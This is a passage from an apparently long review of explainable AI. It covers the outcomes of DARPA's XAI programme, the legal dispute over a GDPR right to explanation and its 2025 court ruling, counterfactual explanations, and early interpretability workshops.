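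The second largest, at $25.550 million, was for Assured Autonomy, which DARPA had described in the 2018 book as an outgrowth of the explainable AI programme. Its researchers looked for mathematical and engineering methods to guarantee that a learning system stays within safe limits. A leader with such a guarantee may not need an explanation to feel confident about using the system. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that explanations matter most when nobody can fully specify the goal. DARPA was in effect paying for research on guarantees and explanations at the same time.

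### IHMC's model of explanation

The IHMC team reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, collected real cases of people explaining complex systems to one another, and produced a model of how receiving an explanation leads a user to use a system well. In Gunning and Aha's diagram of the model, the explanation improves the user's mental model, which helps the user and the system perform better together, and the user's initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust.

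The model was useful mainly because it separated things that researchers often confuse. Suppose software flags a video for an analyst because it appears to show two trucks being loaded, and highlights the trucks and some crates. Researchers can first check the explanation against a list of qualities that good explanations have, without involving the analyst. They can ask the analyst whether the explanation is satisfying, and test the analyst's mental model of the software by asking whether it would also flag a truck parked beside some crates. They can then count how many real events and false alarms the analyst picks out, and check whether the analyst follows the software when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

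An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the next. An analyst may be satisfied with an explanation that highlights the trucks and still not know that a parked truck would fool the software. IHMC therefore wanted users to explore the limits of a system's abilities, including how someone might deceive a neural network.

For the first formal evaluations, in autumn 2018, the Naval Research Laboratory and IHMC gave the teams a template with four experimental conditions. One group used the new system without seeing its explanations, a second saw all of them, and a third saw only some, so that researchers could find out which parts mattered. The fourth group used the best available system that could not produce explanations.

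The last condition would matter to a buyer because a team could make its model less accurate in order to explain it. People might then do better with the explanations than without them, but still do worse than people using an ordinary opaque model. A study without this comparison would count the explanations as a success.

### What the user studies found

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, *Applied AI Letters*, 2021) reports that about 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 or so took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

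That was an enormous change from the expert-system projects, which had tested almost nothing on users. But few of the participants can have been intelligence analysts or test operators. In his notes for the 2016 briefing, Gunning already referred to "surrogate users", although at least the Palo Alto team planned to test its system on drone operators and analysts. Surrogates can show whether an explanation is confusing, but they are less useful for finding out whether an experienced professional with little time and other sources of information would make better decisions with it.

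According to the retrospective, users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that did not. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was difficult enough for them to need help, and explanations that took a lot of effort to interpret could make it worse. They were most helpful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. These findings come from different teams with different tasks, so they are better treated as patterns to test than as rules for designers.

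An experiment at Oregon State shows how mixed the results could be. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, studied 124 people with no training in AI. They watched a program play a simple strategy game that it had learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program receives rewards for good results. One group saw saliency maps of the screen, a second saw bars showing how much reward of each type the program predicted for each possible move, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

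The researchers then scored the participants' written descriptions of how the program made its decisions. Only the people who had seen both kinds of explanation understood the program significantly better than those who had seen none. The group that saw both also found the task much more mentally demanding, and in some situations it was the worst of the four groups at predicting the program's next move. With only one of these measures, the team could have reported a clear success or a clear failure.

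The Oregon State team concluded that none of the four versions was a clear winner and began to wonder whether users needed a procedure as well as an explanation. It borrowed the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what they expected to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Van Lent and his colleagues had built their explanations for the same kind of review in 2004. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked people who knew strategy games to look for faults in a game-playing program. Those who followed a version of the review were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as those who did not. Changing what users did had produced one of the most encouraging results connected with the DARPA programme.

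SRI tested its explanations with a guessing game, which Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Can You Explain That?*. The computer secretly chose an image, and the player tried to identify it by asking questions, which the computer sometimes answered wrongly. When the computer also gave reasons or highlighted the part of the image it had used, players found the right image more often. Even a few correct explanations helped a lot when most of the answers were wrong, presumably because players could tell which answers to ignore. Explanations that players rated as incorrect or unhelpful could make them do worse than having no explanation.

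This comes closer to testing appropriate trust than a questionnaire would, because players had to decide which answers to believe and then face the consequences. But the game has a right answer, whereas an analyst who ignores a warning at work may never learn whether that was a mistake.

Berkeley worked on systems that people can advise as well as question. In *Toward Explainable and Advisable Model for Self-driving Cars*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2021) trained a driving model on videos annotated by people with what the car was doing and why. The model learned to describe what it saw, choose an action that followed from the description, and then set the controls. For example, it might describe a pedestrian crossing and the car stopping as a result. Human advice here meant rules of the same form, which the model learned during training. According to the retrospective, Berkeley found that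 people trusted a system significantly more if it could take advice than if it only gave explanations. This finding leaves open whether the extra trust was justified, which was the more important question by DARPA's own standard.

### Training a model to explain itself

Gunning and his co-authors report that training a system to produce explanations can improve its performance, contrary to the trade-off DARPA had assumed. They suggest that the explanations act as extra teaching. A driving model that only has to copy a human driver's braking might learn to brake whenever the car in front does, and so miss a pedestrian on an empty road. If it also has to mention pedestrians in its explanations, it has to learn to recognise them. The Berkeley model fits this account, since it matched or outperformed earlier models at predicting the right steering and speed.

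The managers cautioned that this would not happen in every case and that researchers still had to work out when it does. There is also good reason to doubt their explanation. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) took models that answer questions about images and trained them to focus on the same parts of the image as people do. The models did better on a test designed to catch those that guess from the wording of the question. Several of the researchers were at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which belonged to the Raytheon BBN team.

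Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) then repeated this kind of training in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, but pointed the models to random parts of the image, which could not teach them where to look. Accuracy improved by a similar amount, so the human explanations had little to do with the improvement. The extra training task seems to have helped by making it harder for the models to memorise the most common answers. Support for the programme's claim about training with explanations therefore depends on whether a study included meaningless explanations for comparison, and most enthusiasm for the claim is probably premature without such studies.

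### Plans that did not survive

The common test problems were the largest part of the original design that DARPA dropped. In its call, DARPA named the second phase "Comparative Evaluations" and promised to test teams on the same problems with the same measures. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were calling the phase "Government Evaluations" and wrote that the developers would help choose the problems. According to the retrospective, the managers had decided that they would learn more by trying many approaches on a wide range of problems.

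They had a point, because it is hard to think of one test that would be fair to both a driving model and a system that finds events in cooking videos. But DARPA had paid eleven teams to try three kinds of method, and without a shared set of test problems nobody could say which kind worked best, or whether an expensive method was better than something as simple as LIME.

In the final year, the evaluators instead introduced an Explanation Scoring System to rate the design of each user study, including its task, choice of participants, hypotheses, data collection and analysis. This probably improved the experiments, since many computer scientists on the teams had never run one with human participants. But the score measured only how well a study was designed, so a team could earn a high one for an experiment showing that its explanations were useless.

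The second loss was the computational model of explanation. In its call, DARPA asked the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into software that could predict how well an explanation would work, deliver it after 24 months and then check its predictions against the user study results. Developers could have used such software to compare hundreds of explanations without recruiting participants.

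DARPA kept promising a computational model in its budget books, and in March 2019 it still told Congress that it would refine the model and show that its predictions were getting better. That summer, Gunning and Aha's schedule referred only to a "theoretical" model. The retrospective acknowledges that a computational model had been too ambitious, but praises the descriptive one that IHMC produced. Researchers can use IHMC's diagram of boxes and arrows to decide what to measure, but not to predict whether an analyst will understand one explanation better than another. Psychologists had no theory precise enough for that, and one small team with four years of funding did not produce one.

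DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's web page from 2016, promised a library of software modules for building future explainable systems, which others could develop further for military or commercial use. In its call, DARPA had hoped for an architecture in which developers could easily add, remove and exchange parts made by different teams. The resulting toolkit, XAITK, was more modest. It is mostly a public collection of the teams' code, papers and reports, along with a more integrated package for saliency maps. Researchers can use it, but the eleven teams' separate contributions do not automatically fit together.

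### The claim to have been a catalyst

Gunning and his co-authors wrote that the DARPA programme had certainly acted as a catalyst for research on explainable AI, among its own teams and elsewhere. The timing is consistent with this, as the count by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues shows explanation techniques spreading from 2017, when the programme's funding began. Gunning and Aha also point to a series of explainable AI workshops at major conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. The field now uses the name DARPA chose, although the abbreviation is older.

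The same timing fits a field that was growing anyway. LIME and rule lists appeared before the call, which used both as examples of promising work, and Lipton had presented his criticism of the word "interpretability" at a workshop earlier that summer. Deep learning was spreading to new uses, and European lawmakers had already adopted their new data protection rules. To separate DARPA's effect from these other developments, someone would have to compare explainable AI with a similar topic that had no large programme. The managers did not attempt this, and they had an obvious interest in the answer. The programme probably sped up a trend that had already begun. Its effect on how researchers worked is easier to believe, because the contracts put specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction on the same teams and required them to run user studies.

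One of the programme's main tests of a user's mental model was whether the user could predict what the AI would do next. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, who were close to the work and mostly at Oregon State, warn that the usual way of scoring these predictions can be misleading. A game-playing program may rate two moves as almost equally good and a third as terrible. A user who expects the second-best move understands the program fairly well, and one who expects the terrible move does not, but ordinary scoring marks both as wrong. In a study with 69 participants, the team instead used a measure called "Loss in Value", which accounts for how much worse the predicted move would have been. If they are right, some of the programme's studies may have missed real improvements in understanding, and others may have found improvements that were not there.

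Simone Stumpf, a researcher in human-computer interaction at the University of Glasgow, co-wrote the 2015 paper that DARPA's call gave as an example of a good explanation interface. Ten years later, she gave a talk called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", summarised in *Explainability in Focus* (2025), the report of a research seminar. She picked out three parts of DARPA's 2016 vision: an explanation should give the reasoning behind a decision, increase the user's knowledge of the AI, and help someone without expertise in AI to reach appropriate trust. By that standard, a study that only asks people whether they like an explanation does not test what DARPA set out to achieve.

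In the programme's evaluation framework, the system makes a recommendation and explains it, and the user then decides. Tim Miller, whose review of the psychology of explanation Gunning and Aha cite, later questioned this arrangement. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argued that people given a recommendation tend either to accept it without much thought or to ignore it, and that explanations often fail to change this. He proposed that systems should help people weigh the evidence for and against several options without recommending one. An analyst would then see the evidence for and against the theory that the trucks are carrying weapons, and would have to form an opinion before the software offered one.

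## The European "right to explanation" as a reason for research

In June 2016, two months before DARPA published its call, the Oxford researchers Goodman and Flaxman told computer scientists that European law would soon oblige companies to explain their algorithms' decisions. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), they wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would "effectively create" a right to such explanations. Legal scholars soon disputed this claim. The EU's highest court did not rule on the question until February 2025, when researchers had been citing the right as a reason for their work for more than eight years.

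### What the regulation says

An EU regulation consists of binding articles and a preamble of recitals, which give the lawmakers' reasons but are not binding by themselves. Four passages of the GDPR are relevant when someone is refused a loan.

| Passage | What it provides | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | A company that obtains personal data must tell people about automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences | Yes |
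| Article 15 | People can ask a company for the same information, in the same words | Yes |
| Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to serious decisions that a machine makes alone, unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or they explicitly consent. In the cases of contract and consent, they can ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | Safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

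Recital 71 is the only one of these passages that mentions explaining a decision. The binding duties are also narrow, applying mainly to decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If a loan officer seriously considers the model's recommendation before refusing, the applicant may not be entitled to any of this.

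Before the GDPR, the EU had restricted automated decisions in similar words in a 1995 directive, which each member state turned into its own national law with its own fines. Goodman and Flaxman pointed out that the GDPR would apply directly in every member state, and to companies anywhere in the world that process EU residents' data. The maximum fine would be €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. People in machine learning probably paid attention more because of the fines than because of the wording.

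### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

Goodman and Flaxman first presented their paper at the same New York workshop as Lipton. They argued that an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out which inputs matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant. Neural networks made such an explanation very hard to give. They saw the difficulties as an opportunity for computer scientists and called them "good problems to have".

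Goodman and Flaxman also used a simulation to show how a lender could discriminate without meaning to. Every applicant, white or non-white, had a 95% chance of repaying. A cautious lender approved applicants only if it was confident, from a sample of 500 people, that their chance was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, they got no loans, because the lender had too few of their records to be confident. Goodman and Flaxman concluded that people need intelligible explanations of algorithms. But the two researchers had found the problem by comparing how the lender treated the two groups, and an explanation of one refusal might not have revealed it.

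Their legal argument took only a few sentences. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, report that the workshop version relied on Recital 71, while a later version relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead. By then, the claim had spread well beyond computer science. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, cite *Wired*, the UK's data protection regulator and a House of Commons committee among those who had taken it up.

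Wachter and her co-authors distinguished two kinds of explanation. A bank, for example, can explain how its credit scoring works in general, such as which data it uses and what a score is for, or it can explain why one applicant got a particular score. It can give the general explanation before or after a decision, but it can explain a particular decision only after making it. The public debate was about explanations of particular decisions, and Wachter and her co-authors argued that the GDPR gave no right to those.

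Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists the safeguards that people can demand, and an explanation is not among them. Recital 71 does mention one, but the EU's Court of Justice had held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. The drafting history suggests that lawmakers left explanation out of Article 22 on purpose. In 2013, the European Parliament proposed including a binding right to an explanation in the article. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested moving it to a recital, and the final text followed the Council.

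Wachter and colleagues gave a different reason why Articles 13 and 14 do not give people a right to have a decision explained. Companies have to provide the information required by these articles around the time they collect the data, before there is a decision to explain. This argument does not work for Article 15, since people can ask for access at any time. For that article, they relied on how courts and governments had treated the 1995 directive, and concluded that it gives only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general.

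The drafting history is good evidence about Article 22 but much weaker evidence about Article 15, because lawmakers who chose not to put a right in one article may still have created something similar in another.

Selbst and Powles based their reply on this gap. They thought that Goodman and Flaxman had hardly argued for the right, and that Wachter and her co-authors had overreacted. In their view, the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13 to 15 is a right to explanation, whatever anyone calls it. They argued that the information must be meaningful to a person without technical training and useful to that person, above all for contesting the decision. They compared translations to support a flexible reading. The French text uses a word meaning "useful", and the German word also suggests "informative". They also feared that companies would cite the title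 of the paper by Wachter and her co-authors in court, although the paper accepted a limited right to an explanation of the system.

They also criticised the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with a complete explanation of the system and the applicant's data can work out the decision. This is right in principle, but a bank with an opaque model would have to summarise it, and a summary of what usually matters may do little to explain the decision about an unusual applicant. The distinction therefore matters most for opaque models, which were the reason for the dispute.

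Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, doubted that the right would help people much even if it existed. They warned of a "transparency fallacy" and noted that people harmed by an algorithm often want something other than an explanation. In a well-known case against Google, for example, a Spanish man wanted a search result about an old debt removed and apparently had no interest in why the software ranked it so highly. They accepted that an explanation could help someone overturn a credit refusal, but saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including the right to have data erased, certification schemes, and the assessments that companies must make of risky uses of data.

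Selbst and Powles suggested that an explanation should let people judge whether they have a discrimination claim. This standard gives some support to Edwards and Veale because, unlike a letter about one loan decision, an assessment of the whole system can compare groups.

### Counterfactual explanations

Later in 2017, two of the scholars who had denied the right helped to invent a method of explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, repeated that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, but thought that companies should give explanations anyway, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In their example, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. The bank can say this without revealing how its model works,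 so its trade secrets stay protected.

The method reverses the usual way of training a model. In training, the computer keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model until its predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the trained model fixed and adjusts the applicant. It creates an imaginary applicant and keeps changing the details to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible. One penalty grows as the model's score for the imaginary applicant moves away from the desired score. The other grows as the imaginary applicant becomes less like the real one. In symbols, the computer minimises

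λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, x′ the imaginary one, f(x′) the model's score for the imaginary applicant, y′ the desired score, and d the distance between the two applicants. The number λ controls how much weight the score gets, and the computer raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

The result depends heavily on how the developer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing the change in each detail by how much that detail typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most details unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

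The researchers tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades, with 0 as the average, from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the network predicted −0.77. The researchers then looked for changes that would have raised the prediction to 0. With a simple measure of distance that ignored how much each detail varies, the answer was an unrealistic grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9, and being white. With the measure they recommended, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose to 33.5, and the student again had to be white. Only the measure had changed, so a company that chooses the measure has some control over the explanation.

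The student cannot follow this advice, but could use it as evidence that the network treats people differently by race. White students would not have seen this evidence, because their counterfactuals changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues therefore cautioned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They thought large-scale statistical analysis was probably a better way to find systematic bias.

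The method also treats each detail as independent of the others. An applicant who earns more by changing jobs will have spent less time with their current employer, and the model may count that against them. Wachter and colleagues knew about this problem but argued that accurate models of cause and effect are very hard to build, and that people can still use counterfactuals to check whether a company has the wrong data about them.

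Counterfactual explanations are the clearest example of a new technical method that came out of the legal dispute. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, helped fund both the paper that proposed them and the earlier paper that argued the right did not exist.

The law's wider influence is harder to measure. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) attributes the re-emergence of explainability research in 2016 to the GDPR, deep learning and demand from safety-critical industries. This is plausible, but the paper gives it as a short history and does not try to separate the three causes. Some computer scientists followed the legal argument. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper on how the design of large computer systems conflicts with the regulation, presents both sides and says the debate has only just begun.

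### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union finally ruled on what Article 15 requires. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the firm replied that this was a trade secret.

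The firm had told CK little that was useful. It said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and it disclosed a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the firm had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should hand over, and the expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated in the same way.

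The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", clearly and concisely enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The firm cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

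The ruling was much closer to Selbst and Powles than to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. The judges found the right in Article 15, tied it to the ability to contest a decision, and compared translations. But they used Recital 71 only to interpret Article 15. Wachter and her co-authors had said that recitals have this role, and that later court decisions might create a right to explanation. Researchers who cited the right in 2016 therefore turned out to be partly correct, although they had stated as fact a reading of the law that was contested at the time.

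The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. They did not approve the method in general, since they left the decision to the Vienna court and a counterfactual may leave out some of the data a firm used.

If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the person can see. The judges found that an Austrian law that normally let companies refuse such requests was incompatible with the GDPR. Review by the authority or court may have mattered more to CK than any method of explanation, because she had good reason to think that the firm's account was false and needed someone with access to the real calculation to check it.

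### Article 86 and the changed dates

The EU created a second right to explanation in its AI Act of 2024. Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the system must be used for a purpose the Act lists as "high-risk", such as credit assessment. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for organisations that use AI, notes that this right also covers decisions in which a human takes part. A loan applicant who may have no claim under the GDPR because a loan officer made the final decision could therefore have one under the AI Act.

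In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying several digital laws. Its changes to the AI Act became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit assessment, employment and education were postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

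Article 86 still appears to apply from the earlier date. The amended Article 113, which sets the timetable, delays three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But one of the delayed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system and owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have delayed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result. Until a court or the Commission settles this, researchers should be careful about describing Article 86 as a duty already in full force.

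The 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR, so it left the right in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling unchanged. The Commission had separately proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including new wording for Article 22.

### Whether the law requires the research

Many companies could comply with the ruling without new research. A lender that adds up points for income, savings and missed payments can tell applicants which data it used and how many more points they needed. US lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before LIME or counterfactual explanations existed.

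Companies with opaque models have a harder problem, and here the law does give a reason for research, though it supports research on inherently interpretable models at least as well as research on post-hoc explanations. A company has to explain the procedure it actually applied. If it used a rule list, it can present the list itself. LIME only approximates an opaque model's procedure, and the Court of Justice has not said whether an approximation is good enough. A company could also give up its opaque model. Selbst and Powles accepted that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, companies cannot lawfully use it for these decisions.

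The law also requires an explanation to be intelligible to the person who receives it, who may know nothing about statistics. Computer scientists cannot show this with calculations alone. A paper that cites the GDPR but measures only how closely an explanation matches a model does not show whether people can understand the explanation. To show that a method could satisfy Article 15, researchers would need to give its explanations to people like CK and find out whether they could use them to contest a wrong decision.

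The GDPR is the wrong law to cite for a lot of other research. It gives engineers no right to saliency maps for debugging, and drone operators no right to know why a drone changed course. The delayed part of the AI Act comes closer to the needs of end users. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that buy them to interpret the output, and the people overseeing a system must be able to guard against relying on it too much. A paper on helping loan officers decide when to overrule a model could reasonably cite those duties, but they do not apply to credit assessment until December 2027.

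## Workshops and conferences, and how far the disciplines met

Goodman and Flaxman presented their claim about European law at a one-day workshop in New York on 23 June 2016. Lipton criticised the word "interpretability" at the same workshop, and the inventors of LIME had a paper on the programme. Over the next few years, a fairly small group of organisers used meetings like this one to turn scattered papers into a recognisable field. They had more trouble bringing in psychologists, lawyers and the people who would use the explanations.

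### The ICML workshop

The New York workshop, Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. According to ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), the organisers were Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM, and Microsoft provided the room. The organisers wanted to bring together researchers who studied interpretable machine learning, and the topics were technical: models that people can read, methods for explaining models that they can't, and visual tools.

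The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) contain 24 papers. The invited speakers were more varied than the topics suggest, and included an economist, Susan Athey, and a psychologist, Jacob Feldman. Neither Lipton's paper nor Goodman and Flaxman's, both of which people argued about for years, proposed a new explanation method.

The subject was scattered across several ICML workshops that day. Besides the interpretability workshop, there was one on visualising neural networks and another on keeping machine learning reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Percy Liang helped to organise the reliability workshop and was an invited speaker at the interpretability one. Adrian Weller, another organiser of the reliability workshop, co-edited the interpretability proceedings a year later.

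The workshop moved with ICML to Sydney in 2017 and shrank. Kim, Malioutov and colleagues (2017) list only nine papers in *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, although one of them introduced a method for dividing credit for a prediction among the inputs to a large set of decision trees, a kind of model many lenders use. The 2018 workshop in Stockholm had 17 contributed talks. Tomsett and colleagues presented their paper on whom a system should be interpretable to, and another team reported on whether people trust a model more when told it is accurate.

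The workshop was in its fifth year by 2020, and ICML lists seven organisers. They reused a sentence from 2016 about "a very exciting time to study interpretable machine learning" to introduce it, and still described it as a meeting for AI researchers.

### The NIPS debate of 2017

In December 2016, Kim ran a workshop on interpretable machine learning with Andrew Gordon Wilson and William Herlands at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the other large machine-learning conference (NIPS, 2016). A year later, Wilson and Herlands organised a symposium at NIPS in Long Beach, California, with Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana. In NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they promised to connect lines of research that were often considered in isolation, including work in social science, human-computer interaction and ethics. They also used the symposium to launch the explainability challenge that used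 FICO's data.

The papers were less varied than the description suggested. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) lists 25, on subjects including stressed plants, Amazon's catalogue and the retina. Only two titles mention the people who would receive or judge an explanation: "The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!" and "The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability". Authors chose subject labels when they posted their papers online, and none of the 25 has the label for human-computer interaction. This is a crude measure, since a machine-learning researcher who runs a user study may still label it as machine learning.

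The symposium is best remembered for a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists three of the speakers. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued that it is not. *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the debate, and a reader's comment on the post summarises the main arguments.

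By this account, LeCun thought that testing is what matters in the end. People took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and drug developers test new medicines in stages and stop a trial if too many patients die. Caruana answered with the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. He thought that people can find faults in testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

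LeCun and Caruana seem to have had different kinds of test in mind. Machine-learning researchers usually set aside some of their data and check the model's predictions on it. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test, because the patients with asthma in that data had also received the extra care that kept them alive. A drug trial gives patients different treatments and compares the outcomes. A trial in which the model decided who went to hospital would probably have revealed the fault, but some patients with asthma might have died first.

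LeCun's comparison with medicine is therefore a better argument for careful trials of AI systems than for relying on accuracy scores. The blogger complained similarly in a reply to readers that neither the design nor the ethics of trials had been noticeable in predictive AI. Reading the model costs less than a trial and harms nobody, but it works only if the reader can recognise a fault. Doctors knew enough about asthma to see that the rule was absurd, but they might have missed a false pattern involving an obscure blood test.

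The blogger thought interpretability matters most when new data are expensive or impossible to get, and hardly at all in a game like Go, where a program can generate as much data as it needs. The post also criticised the organisers for choosing only men for the debate. According to NIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017), three of the five speakers on the symposium's other panel were women, but all five worked in machine learning.

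Some organisers at the same conference were already impatient with the field. They added "Now what?" to the title of another workshop, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (NeurIPS, 2017), and noted in its description that there had been several workshops on the subject and that researchers still had to show their methods were useful in practice.

### Twenty-three papers on a reading list

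The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) covers more of AI than ICML or NIPS does, including robots, planning and systems that reason with rules. IJCAI (2017) listed Explainable AI as one of 39 workshops at that year's conference in Melbourne. Before the meeting, the organisers asked people to suggest related papers and posted a list of 23 on the workshop's website.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, used this list to check whether AI researchers were drawing on other disciplines' knowledge of explanation. Howe worked in psychology and the other two in computing, all at the University of Melbourne. They suspected that AI researchers were building explanations to suit themselves, just as programmers left in charge of design tend to build software that suits programmers.

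They set aside one article, a psychologist's survey of research on explanation, and judged another five to be off topic. That left 17. An article scored 1 for its sources if it cited at least one work on how people explain things and that work was supported by experiments on human behaviour. It scored 2 if it also described an algorithm based on that research. Separately, it scored 1 for validation if its evaluation used data from human behavioural studies. The paper lists both scores for each article, and the following table combines them.

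| Cited social-science research on explanation | Evaluated with people | Not evaluated with people | Nothing to evaluate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| No | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Miller and colleagues concluded that the social sciences had too little influence and that serious experiments with people were rare. They write that four papers cited relevant research on human explanation, but their own scores give five. In their table, none of the 17 papers both cited such research and tested ideas on people, a result they don't discuss.

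The true numbers may be even lower. The only on-topic paper to score 2 was a 2005 survey of explanation in systems that reason from past cases. A 2 was supposed to require an algorithm, but the scorers noted that this paper had nothing to evaluate. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso's paper on the Army's training game was one of the four that received a point for validation, but its survey of soldiers did not cover the explanations.

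Miller and colleagues surveyed only seventeen papers to support an argument, and they called the survey "merely illustrative". But they had not chosen the papers themselves, so the list is better evidence than their own selection would have been. Their test was also strict about sources, since a paper that relied only on the philosophy of explanation would have scored 0. LIME scored 0 too, but they praised it because its inventors had run their own experiments on how people judge explanations. They thought most researchers would do better to start from existing findings than to rediscover them, and they didn't want every paper to include a user study.

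### What Miller found in the social sciences

Miller set out those findings in a long review that he circulated in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019. The review draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The shorter paper with Howe and Sonenberg summarises its main points.

Most importantly, explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which philosophers call the foil. Suppose Mr Jones opens a window and somebody asks why. "Because he was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the window shut. It is useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that choice equally well.

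An applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan may have one of several alternatives, or foils, in mind. The applicant may want to know why the bank didn't approve the loan, why it didn't offer a smaller sum, or why it approved a neighbour with a similar income. Each question needs a different answer, and software can't easily tell which one the applicant means. But a contrastive question can be easier to answer than a general one. To explain why the neighbour got a loan and the applicant didn't, the bank needs only the differences between the two applications, not every cause of either decision.

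Explanations are also selective. People rarely want a complete list of causes, so they usually give one or two and let the listener fill in the rest. They prefer causes that are recent, unusual or within somebody's control. A bank that followed these habits would mention the unusual 48-month term the applicant chose before the general level of interest rates.

Finally, explanations are social. One person explains something to another, usually in conversation, and both expect the speaker to say only what is true, relevant and necessary. A good explanation therefore depends on what the listener already knows. MYCIN's WHY command allowed a kind of conversation, but it didn't distinguish between students and consultants.

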